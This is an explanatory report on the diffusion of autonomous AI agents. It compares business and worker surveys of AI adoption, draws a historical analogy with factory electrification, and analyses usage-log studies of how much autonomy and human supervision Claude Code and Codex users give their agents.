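# The Spread of Autonomous AI Agents and Its Effect on AI Capability

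## What it means for autonomous AI to spread

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use the same kind of model. Software developers were the first to adopt agents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a coding agent called Codex in April 2025. The number of people using it each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with the company, based on usage records. By then people were also using Codex to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication.

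Economists call the spread of an existing technology through firms and society its diffusion. Anyone planning around the diffusion of AI agents needs to know how fast agents will spread and into which kinds of work. They also need to know whether that spread will raise productivity and whether it will speed up capability growth, the rate at which the abilities of the best AI models rise. Wider use could speed up capability growth in three ways: paying customers finance the next models, developers learn from heavy use where their agents fail, and AI does the research and engineering that produce better AI, which is called AI R&D automation. A forecaster can correctly predict how fast agents spread and still misjudge the effects. Electric motors, for example, spread through American factories for decades with little effect on measured productivity.

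### Agents and chatbots

Suppose an employee returns from a trip with thirty receipts in her mailbox and an expense claim to file. With a chatbot, she can paste in the foreign currency amounts and get back a table of converted figures. She still has to enter them in the expense system, attach each receipt and write to the hotel whose invoice is missing. With an agent, she gives one instruction and access to her mailbox and the expense system. The agent opens the receipts, looks up the exchange rates, fills in the form, attaches the files, writes to the hotel and stops when the claim is ready for her to submit.

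An error in the chatbot's table has no effect until she copies it somewhere, but if the agent gets a figure wrong or words a message badly, the figure is already in the form and the message has already gone to the hotel. The agent also processes much more text. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which providers use to price their service, and the agent uses tokens on every receipt, on the form and on the result of each action. In a 2026 comparison that Johnston and colleagues summarise, Yang and co-authors matched tasks across two Perplexity products, a search assistant and a more autonomous product called Computer. Computer did substantially more of the work, shortened the time to completion and widened the range of tasks that users attempted.

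In practice the two kinds of product overlap. In one week of June 2026, Codex used at least one outside tool in 60.3 per cent of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work in reply to a user), and ChatGPT did so in 21.9 per cent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and defines one as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. By that definition, a good part of ordinary ChatGPT use would count as agent use. Requiring several steps narrows the definition, but any definition leaves some unclear cases, and two surveys may report different numbers of agent users only because they define "agent" differently.

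Agents vary in autonomy, which is how much they do without a person approving or directing each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has very little autonomy by default because it asks its user to approve every action.

### Invention, product, adoption

A new AI ability changes people's work only after researchers produce it, a developer builds it into a usable product, and people adopt that product. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientist Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, calls these stages invention, innovation and diffusion, and uses them to argue that AI's effects will unfold slowly. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies the stages to legal practice, where a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse.

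Each stage moves at its own pace. Invention depends on the pace of the AI laboratories and is measured by frontier capability, meaning what the best existing model can do under test conditions. Frontier capability can jump on the day a laboratory releases a model. One common measure for agents is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which tests AI models, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours for a 50 per cent success rate.

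Building a product around a model takes work that no test of the model measures. A model that can handle an expense claim cannot help a traveller until someone connects it to her mailbox, lets it write to the expense system and gives her a way to check what it did. The first Codex ran only from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions, which shut out most people in other jobs. OpenAI later added desktop apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to users on its free plan. Since August 2025, Codex has grown faster among people who do not write software than among those who do.

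Adoption, whether a firm or person uses the technology at all, depends on factors outside the product, such as budgets, security rules, habit and whether a manager expects it. Johnston and colleagues have good evidence that these factors matter, because they compared three groups that were offered the same products. Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the output tokens that OpenAI's own workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. The share was 63.3 per cent among customers on business plans and 16.5 per cent among individual users. If only the model's ability mattered, the three figures should be close together. Part of the gap must reflect differences in the groups' work. OpenAI is also an unusual workplace, where employees have no usage limits, swap techniques with colleagues and work for the company that sells the product. Its figure is best read as showing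 use with nearly every obstacle removed, whereas a typical firm still faces most of those obstacles.

### Three parts of spread

Adopters of agents vary enormously in their intensity of use, meaning how much they use the technology, in hours, tokens or tasks. People loosely refer to adoption, intensity and autonomy together as the spread of agents, but the three can change separately.

Two invented firms, each with 200 staff, illustrate this. At Alder, an accountancy practice, nearly everyone has an agent that spends half an hour a week filing incoming invoices and sending payment reminders, and nobody checks the individual messages. At Brook, a software company, a small group of programmers work with agents for most of the day, but a security policy requires them to approve almost every command.

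| Per week | Alder | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use an agent | 160 (80%) | 30 (15%) |
| Agent hours per user | 0.5 | 25 |
| Total agent hours | 80 | 750 |
| Share of those hours with no person approving each step | 95% | 10% |
| Unsupervised agent hours | 76 | 75 |

Alder has much higher adoption and autonomy, and Brook has much higher intensity, so which firm has "more" agent use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A seller of tokens would rather have Brook as a customer. Someone worried about errors that no human sees would find the two about equal, since the last row is the product of the others: 200 × 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 76 for Alder and 200 × 0.15 × 25 × 0.10 = 75 for Brook. Because the parts multiply, modest growth in each can produce a large total increase. For example, 20 per cent more users, each using agents for 50 per cent more hours, makes 80 per cent more agent hours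 (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). If Brook relaxed its policy until half its agent hours ran without approval, its unsupervised hours would rise from 75 to 375 with no new users or extra hours of use, so a survey of how many people use agents would not detect the increase.

Real figures show the same gap between share of users and share of use. Fewer than 1 per cent of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex accounted for 16.5 per cent of that group's output tokens. Among business customers, 17.3 per cent of users had used Codex, and it accounted for 63.3 per cent of output tokens. Those shares imply that the average Codex user on a business plan generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user generated in ChatGPT. For individuals, the ratio is twenty or higher. Tokens overstate the difference in useful work by an unknown amount, because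 an agent generates them as fast when it fails as when it succeeds. Use can also be measured in hours. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions put average use at 20 hours a week, though that average doesn't show how much a few very heavy users raise it.

A model's ability limits how autonomously it can work, and people often give it much less autonomy than it can handle. Anthropic calls this gap the deployment overhang. Its main evidence is how long Claude Code works without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest thousandth of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps at each model release if ability were the only constraint. The overhang probably exists, but Anthropic itself warns against measuring it by comparing the 45 minutes with METR's five hours. METR's figure measures how long a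 task would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the software ran. METR's tests also involve no user who interrupts and no real consequences.

Growth in one part can also lower the average of another. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and around the same time the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that a larger and more varied group of users changed the mix of turns, and that people may also have gone from holiday projects back to more tightly defined office work. If so, long-standing users may not have trusted their agents any less.

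### The electrified factory

A technology can be in wide use for decades before it brings large gains. In the late 1980s, economists were trying to explain why computers had brought so little productivity growth. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) looked for an answer in the American factories of 1900, about twenty years after Edison's lamp and first power stations.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how such a factory worked. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant. When electric motors arrived in the 1880s, owners mostly replaced the engine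 with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and rows. In textile mills, a single large motor might drive more than a thousand looms.

The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about a half to three per cent of the cost of production, so this saved less than one per cent of total cost. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, brought larger gains. Owners could arrange machines in the sequence of the work, move them when needed and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. New buildings could also be lighter because their roofs no longer carried heavy machinery. Manufacturers reported 20 to 30 per cent more output, and sometimes more than that, from the same floor space, machines and workforce. These were their own estimates, summarised by the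 engineer F. B. Crocker at a meeting in 1901, and their factories were well ahead of common practice. Even if the true gains were much smaller, they would still far exceed the saving on coal.

Electric motors made up under 5 per cent of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. This roughly follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Productivity growth picked up later. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculate that total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) in American manufacturing grew by less than one per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than five per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Even when motors made up about half of capacity, the productivity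 statistics gave little sign of this surge.

David's main explanation for the delay was that the old plants still worked. Owners would have lost money by scrapping serviceable steam-driven factories, so unit drive spread largely as firms put up new buildings. Know-how was also scarce. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes a passage in which David stressed that firms had to work out the details in many kinds of plant and many places, which built up a body of architects and engineers who understood the new method. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines to take a motor, and cheap power from central stations came only in the 1910s.

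Economists use the term complementary investment for the redesign, training and data work that a firm needs before a new technology pays off. For an agent, the data work can mean putting a firm's records into a form the agent can use, a step that had no counterpart when factories adopted electric motors. The firm spends this money before it sees a return, which is one reason measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. An agent that drafts replies to customers in seconds brings little gain if each reply still waits two days for a supervisor's signature, just as an electric motor brought little gain when it only turned a factory's old drive shaft. The firm gains more when it decides which replies need a signature and trains people to check a sample of the rest.

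Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that finds use across most industries and prompts further inventions there, such as factory layouts built around unit drive. As one would expect of such a technology, productivity growth in the 1920s accelerated across 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Whether agents belong in this class is less settled. David and Wright, who readily apply the label to electricity, complain that economists have applied it to too many technologies. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the actions that agents took through its public interface for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Whether agents qualify depends heavily on how well models generalise, meaning how well they perform on kinds of work they were not specifically trained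 for.

They are equally wary of giving the electric motor all the credit for the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and the hourly wage of industrial labour, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise just as electricity made it possible. Easy conditions for investment also helped. The length of the delay therefore depended partly on the circumstances of the time, and we can't use it to predict how long agents will take. A firm that adopts an agent has no steam engine to write off, which should shorten the wait. But it still has to develop people who know how to organise work around the new tool, which for electric power took a generation of engineers.

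## Counting the firms and people who use AI agents

Forecasting the spread of agents requires an estimate of how many firms and people use them now, but the published figures for 2026 vary widely. The US Census Bureau estimates that about a quarter of American firms use AI. The consultancy McKinsey reports 89 per cent, and the bank Goldman Sachs reports 86 per cent for a group of small businesses. All three figures cover AI of any kind, including ordinary chatbots. McKinsey and Goldman Sachs also asked about agents specifically and got much lower numbers. Differences in who answered, what they were asked, and whether larger firms counted for more explain part of the disagreement.

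### The Census survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most representative of these counts. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, reaching each business once every twelve weeks. The sample covers all kinds of employer except farms, according to a National Academies poster on the survey. According to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 20,000 businesses replied to each of the last four surveys of 2025. That is one in ten of the businesses contacted, and those that reply may differ from those that don't.

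The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. A shop that uses a chatbot once a quarter would usually answer no to the first question, although a survey without a time limit would count it.

From September 2023 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI used "in any of its business functions". The last October survey under the old wording gave 10 per cent (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*). The first survey under the new wording gave 17.3 per cent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied. Allen compared five large industries and found that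 the figure rose proportionally most in manufacturing, by 159 per cent, and least in professional services, by 47 per cent. Presumably many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line.

Under the new wording, the figure rose over eleven months from 17.3 per cent to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The change in wording had already added about as much in a few weeks. A growth curve for this question should therefore start in November 2025, because a curve through the whole series would count the change in wording as growth.

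Individual readings also wobble. The figure fell from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent between late January and early February 2026 and took a month to recover. Successive surveys go to different businesses, so an average of six of them, which covers the whole sample once, is a safer guide than the latest number. Willison's averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 show how much depends on size:

| Number of staff | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks |
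|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use differs little among firms with fewer than 50 staff, though the very smallest are slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Above 50 staff, use rises steeply with size. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of this series titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Under the narrow question, the rate among the largest firms had fallen from about 14 per cent to 12 per cent over the summer. A year later, under the broad question, it was about 41 per cent, up from roughly 30 per cent in February 2026.

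Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that in surveys between November 2025 and January 2026, 22 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months. In the two July 2026 surveys, 21.5 and 21.8 per cent were using it.

### "Super Intelligence or SI"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Census Bureau applied the order to the survey from 19 October, and now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the question's examples, which had been technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, with uses such as marketing, pricing and customer service.

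The headline figure barely moved, going from 24.6 per cent to 24.2 per cent in the first survey with the new words and 25.0 per cent in the second. The other answers moved more. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first survey "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent and "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent. If the surveys still draw around 20,000 replies, a jump of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The new name probably confused some respondents, though the Bureau has not explained the rise and nobody has established its cause.

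Whether AI use rose or fell now depends on how those uncertain answers are treated. As a share of all firms, users fell by 0.4 points. As a share of firms that gave a definite answer, they rose from 27.2 per cent (24.6 out of 90.4) to 28.1 per cent (24.2 out of 86.1). A forecaster can reasonably continue the series past October 2026, but should mark the break and watch the "do not know" share as well as the headline figure. Figures for smaller groups need more caution. The share of users in health care and social assistance dropped from 27.6 to 24.6 per cent in the same fortnight, though nothing suggests that clinics stopped using AI.

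### Why surveys of the same weeks gave 18, 41 and 78 per cent

Allen compares three American surveys from November and December 2025, so differences in country and date can explain little of the gap between their results. The Census figure was 18 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys senior executives, got 78 per cent. The Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey, found that 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at work.

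| | Census Bureau | Atlanta Fed | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Businesses, about 90% of them with under 50 staff | Senior executives, 38% of them at firms with under 50 staff | Individuals |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | The firm has adopted AI | The person uses generative AI at work |
| How answers count | Each firm once | Each firm in proportion to its staff | Each worker once |
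| Result | 18% | 78% | 41% |

Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. The Atlanta Fed weights its answers by employment, so its 78 per cent approximates the share of workers whose firm has adopted AI. Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census figure the same way, which raised it from 18 to 32 per cent. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

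The wording of the Census question explains some more of the difference. Allen suspects that firms still read it as asking about substantial use, because the Bureau originally framed it that way. The working paper offers a way to test how much this matters, because for a time the Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. They did in 23 per cent of firms, or 41 per cent when weighted by employment. Some firms reported use by workers but not by the business, and others the reverse, so the employment-weighted share reporting either would be higher than 41 per cent.

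Some of the remaining gap between the surveys could come from differences in who answers them. About 10 to 11 per cent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms did, the Census share of firms using AI would rise only to about 29 per cent. Senior executives should know more, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. Nobody has measured how strong that pressure is. The share of workers whose firm uses AI is probably between 41 and 78 per cent, and these surveys cannot narrow the range much further.

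The household figure counts people, so it should be lower than the share of workers at adopting firms. It is lower than the Atlanta Fed's 78 per cent and the 54 per cent that the same executives gave for large language models, but it fits the Census figures less well. In the Census figures, 41 per cent of employees work at firms where someone uses AI for tasks, so the household figure of 41 per cent would require every employee at those firms to use it. Either many Census respondents don't know that their staff use AI, or the household survey overcounts users. Part of the mismatch comes from coverage, because the household survey includes the self-employed and public employees.

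Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses, the household survey for the share of workers, and the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools.

### How many firms use agents

The Census Bureau mentions agents only as an example of AI, so a count of agent users has to come from elsewhere. The best-known survey is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted them by each country's share of world output. McKinsey defined agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At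 smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

Almost 600 respondents came from large organisations, so a rise of 13 points is well beyond chance. McKinsey also says that the 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern as the full sample. The trend among large organisations therefore deserves some trust, but the level deserves less. McKinsey counts respondents, so one big company could appear several times, and 36 per cent of respondents work for organisations above the billion-dollar line. Size alone cannot explain why 89 per cent report using AI, because Bonney and colleagues found that even the very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the heaviest users in the Census data, reached only 50 to 60 per cent. People who answer an AI survey from a consultancy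 that sells advice on AI probably work in firms that are already interested in it.

Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its 10,000 Small Businesses programme, an entrepreneurship course, in August 2026. The share using AI was 86 per cent, up from 77 per cent in 2025 and 56 per cent in 2024 (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). In the Census data, 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50 staff use AI. Both figures cover small firms, so the gap must come from differences in the question asked and from the kind of owner who signs up for a business course and then answers its surveys.

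In the Goldman Sachs survey of US small business owners, 18 per cent of those who use AI say they have fully integrated it into their core operations, which is 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. The share using agentic AI is also 18 per cent, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) lists the agentic AI figure among the tools of owners who already use AI, so it too comes to about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. Chatbots are far more common, used by 86 per cent of the owners who use AI.

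These surveys allow a rough estimate of how many American firms use agents. Take the Census figure of 24.6 per cent for AI of any kind and multiply it by the share of AI users who have agents:

- With Goldman Sachs's 18 per cent, the result is about 4 per cent of firms.
- With McKinsey's smaller organisations, the 22 per cent scaling agents amount to about a quarter of the 89 per cent who use AI, and the result is about 6 per cent of firms.
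- Counting McKinsey's smaller organisations that are only experimenting or running pilots as well, 59 per cent have some contact with agents. That is two-thirds of AI users, and the result is about 16 per cent of firms.

The first two estimates are more useful than the third, because an experiment may involve only one employee. They may be too high, because graduates of a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners. They may also be too low, because a firm that answers yes to the Census question may be a more serious user than one that answers yes to McKinsey's, and so more likely to have agents. Weighting by employment would raise all three results considerably.

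### Payments and company filings

Some researchers use payment records instead of surveys. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for businesses, counts the customers that pay for an AI product in a given month. The share was 55.9 per cent in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of the main measures. Payments are stronger evidence than survey answers, but they do not prove that anyone used the product. Ramp's data also exclude free tools and purchases made elsewhere, and its customers are not representative of American businesses.

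Yu and colleagues used a much stricter test. They took the paragraphs that mention AI from the annual reports that large American companies in the S&P 500 index must file with the stock-market regulator. A language model then scored each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and financial performance). For 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, meaning that they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Two-thirds of those companies were in the technology sector.

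Because the law forbids false statements in these filings, boasting should inflate the scores less than it inflates survey answers. The scores also miss a lot of routine use, since a company has little reason to tell investors that its staff draft emails with a chatbot. The Census Bureau found that 35.3 per cent of firms with 250 or more staff used AI in late March 2026, and most S&P 500 companies are many times that size. The 21 per cent that scored 4 or 5 is best read as the share of large companies that have built AI into their business, and these companies may matter more than the rest to a forecaster interested in profits or jobs.

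### What happens after a firm adopts

Counts of adopters don't show how heavily each one uses AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) measured this from OpenAI's records. It tracked weekly messages, active users and tokens between January 2024 and March 2026 at organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that a company pays for and manages centrally. For 1,764 organisations, it also matched use to job titles six months after each had signed up. A separate comparison with stock-market data showed that adopters were larger and more valuable than other listed American companies, and spent more on research and on sales and administration.

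Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold. Among firms that had signed up by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If the total started at 100, it rose by about 600, and about 300 of that came from firms that were already customers. A count of adopters would have missed that half of the growth.

Employees in many kinds of jobs at the firms used the product, but use was very uneven. Marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and junior employees sent many more than senior ones. A firm's purchase is therefore a poor guide to which employees use AI in their work.

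The study has some limits as evidence about agents. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote it, and a company with no ChatGPT Enterprise account may well use a competitor's product. Nearly all the tokens in this period came from chat, very few from Codex. Yet by June 2026, a few months later, Codex produced most of the output tokens among the business customers that Johnston and colleagues studied. The two studies may not cover the same customers, but a shift of this size suggests that agents took over much of the heavy use at these firms within one spring, too quickly for an annual or biennial survey of firms to detect.

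### Workers, households and countries

The share of workers who say they use AI is higher than the share of firms that do. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of American workers in the Census Bureau's March 2026 household survey had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. In the Bureau's business survey that month, 19 per cent of firms reported using AI. Large employers account for some of the gap. A list of specific tasks may also remind people of uses that a general question would not, which could be one reason the workers' figure is higher than the 41 per cent from November.

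In the November household survey, 35 per cent of the workforce had used generative AI at work at least once in the previous week, but only 12 per cent had used it every day. When the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives, their most common answer was that they used AI for up to one hour a week. About half of the population used generative AI outside work.

The usual figure for consumers worldwide is ChatGPT's weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier paper by Chatterji and other co-authors, put them at about 700 million in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. This counts anyone who sends a message during the week, so it is a poor measure of agent use.

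Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 showed that such use varies widely across countries. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Singapore scored about 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Richer countries generally scored higher. The measure covers only one company's customers, so a country where most people prefer another provider would appear to lag.

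Official statistics on firms are broader but slower. *ИИ играет по-крупному* (Kommersant, 2026) summarises a review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that 20.3 per cent of firms across its members used AI in 2025, and 52.1 per cent of those with 250 or more staff. Use was highest in information technology, professional services and finance, and low in construction, transport and hospitality. The average is close to the American figure, and large firms use AI more than small ones in both. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 69 per cent in a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, so executives report more use than official surveys do outside America as well. National statistics offices don't all ask the same question, and a change to the American one in November 2025 moved the count by seven points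 in a few weeks. A five-point gap between two countries may therefore reflect only differences in their questionnaires.

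## Measuring how much autonomy agents are given

Surveys and payment records can show that a firm has agents, but not how closely anyone supervises them. AI companies' usage logs are a better source for that, because they record when an agent started work, which tools it used and when a person stepped in. The two largest studies come from companies that examined their own products. Anthropic published its study of Claude Code and of its public interface for developers in February 2026, and Johnston and colleagues published a study of OpenAI's Codex in June.

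Each study covers only its own company's customers. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the records, so the models' mistakes affect the results. Both companies also earn more when customers delegate more, which gives them a reason to conclude that people give agents less autonomy than they can handle. Counts of minutes and tokens leave little room for that bias, but judgements about how hard a task was or whether a person was involved deserve more doubt.

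### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic's simplest measure is the length of a turn, which ends when Claude Code finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew to over 45 minutes. Someone who gives Claude Code 40 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once every five working weeks. The 99.9th percentile is a reasonable guide to the most ambitious uses of agents, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about ordinary use.

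The flat median may hide longer turns among established users. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and new users tend to give it short, closely watched jobs, which could have offset any increase.

Turn length also changes for reasons unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic sells a faster mode of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 18 minutes, though the user would have delegated just as much. Waiting lengthens turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* (2026) analysed Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software to track their engineering teams. In a small sample of the longest turns, one agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks on its code. Another was running a scheduled job every ten minutes and producing nothing.

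Jellyfish found a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's, since Jellyfish's formula counts even the shortest turn as one minute. The 94 minutes is about double Anthropic's peak, but Jellyfish's records are from a few months later and cover only companies, so the two figures don't show that the longest turns doubled in length.

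### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code users can change its default setting so that it no longer asks them to approve every action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share was over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

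Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves each file edit in advance has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong. If that is right, interruption rates can rise along with autonomy, and an analyst who treats interruptions as a sign of distrust would wrongly conclude that autonomy was falling.

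Experience probably has a smaller effect on automatic approval than the rise from 20 to 40 per cent suggests. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Such heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start, and those who disliked the tool had already left. Some of the rise must also come from people discovering the setting. Today's newcomers therefore won't necessarily all end up at 40 per cent.

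Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 12 per cent of stops were to request missing passwords or access. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so some of the apparent caution among users is due to the developer's decision.

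### Actions with a person involved

Anthropic can follow a whole session only in its own products. When other companies build agents on Claude, Anthropic sees only individual tool calls, such as a search or a file edit. Claude classified 998,481 of these calls for the study. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain actions. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

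The 73 per cent is an upper limit on the human involvement that Anthropic could see. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore had no visible human involvement. People may still have checked some of those calls later, inside customers' own systems, where Anthropic can't see.

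The measured level of supervision also depends on whether one counts agents or calls. Suppose nine supervised agents make ten calls each and one unsupervised agent makes 210. People then supervise 90 per cent of the agents but only 30 per cent of the calls (90 out of 300). Anthropic's 73 per cent is a share of calls, so it gives most weight to agents that take many small steps, which are often coding agents. It is not the share of companies that keep a person involved.

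People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). This seems backwards if supervision is meant to catch serious mistakes. Anthropic says the likely reasons are that approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who grant agents more independence anyway.

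Records of use can't show what an agent had permission to do but never did. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, instead proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the software around the model that runs it as an agent. This is cheaper and safer than watching the agent at work because nobody has to run it. A firm could use the method to compare agents before deployment, though the code can't show whether the person approving an action reads it first.

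### What people hand to Codex

The table shows Codex's share of output tokens alongside two other measures that Johnston and colleagues took for the same three groups in the weeks up to 11 June 2026.

| | Individual users | Business users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
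| Codex users who used a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The token share is the most quoted of these figures but the least informative about autonomy, because it shows which product people used, not how closely they watched it. It also depends on the method of averaging. Among engineers on business plans, the average user produced 26.8 per cent of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3 per cent of all tokens the engineers produced, because many engineers barely used Codex and those who used it heavily produced far more text than the rest. The lower figure is a better guide to how a typical engineer works, while the higher one is more useful for estimating demand for computing.

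Running several agents at once is closer to what people mean by autonomy, because nobody can watch five agents step by step. In that week, 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's staff who used Codex had five or more agents working at the same time at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never had more than one.

Running time shows a similar spread. The median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. That figure had grown by nearly 88 per cent since 7 April. Among outside users, running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25 per cent on business plans and 50 per cent on personal ones, from much lower levels. The researchers added overlapping turns together and counted pauses of up to 30 minutes, so the totals include some time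 agents spent waiting.

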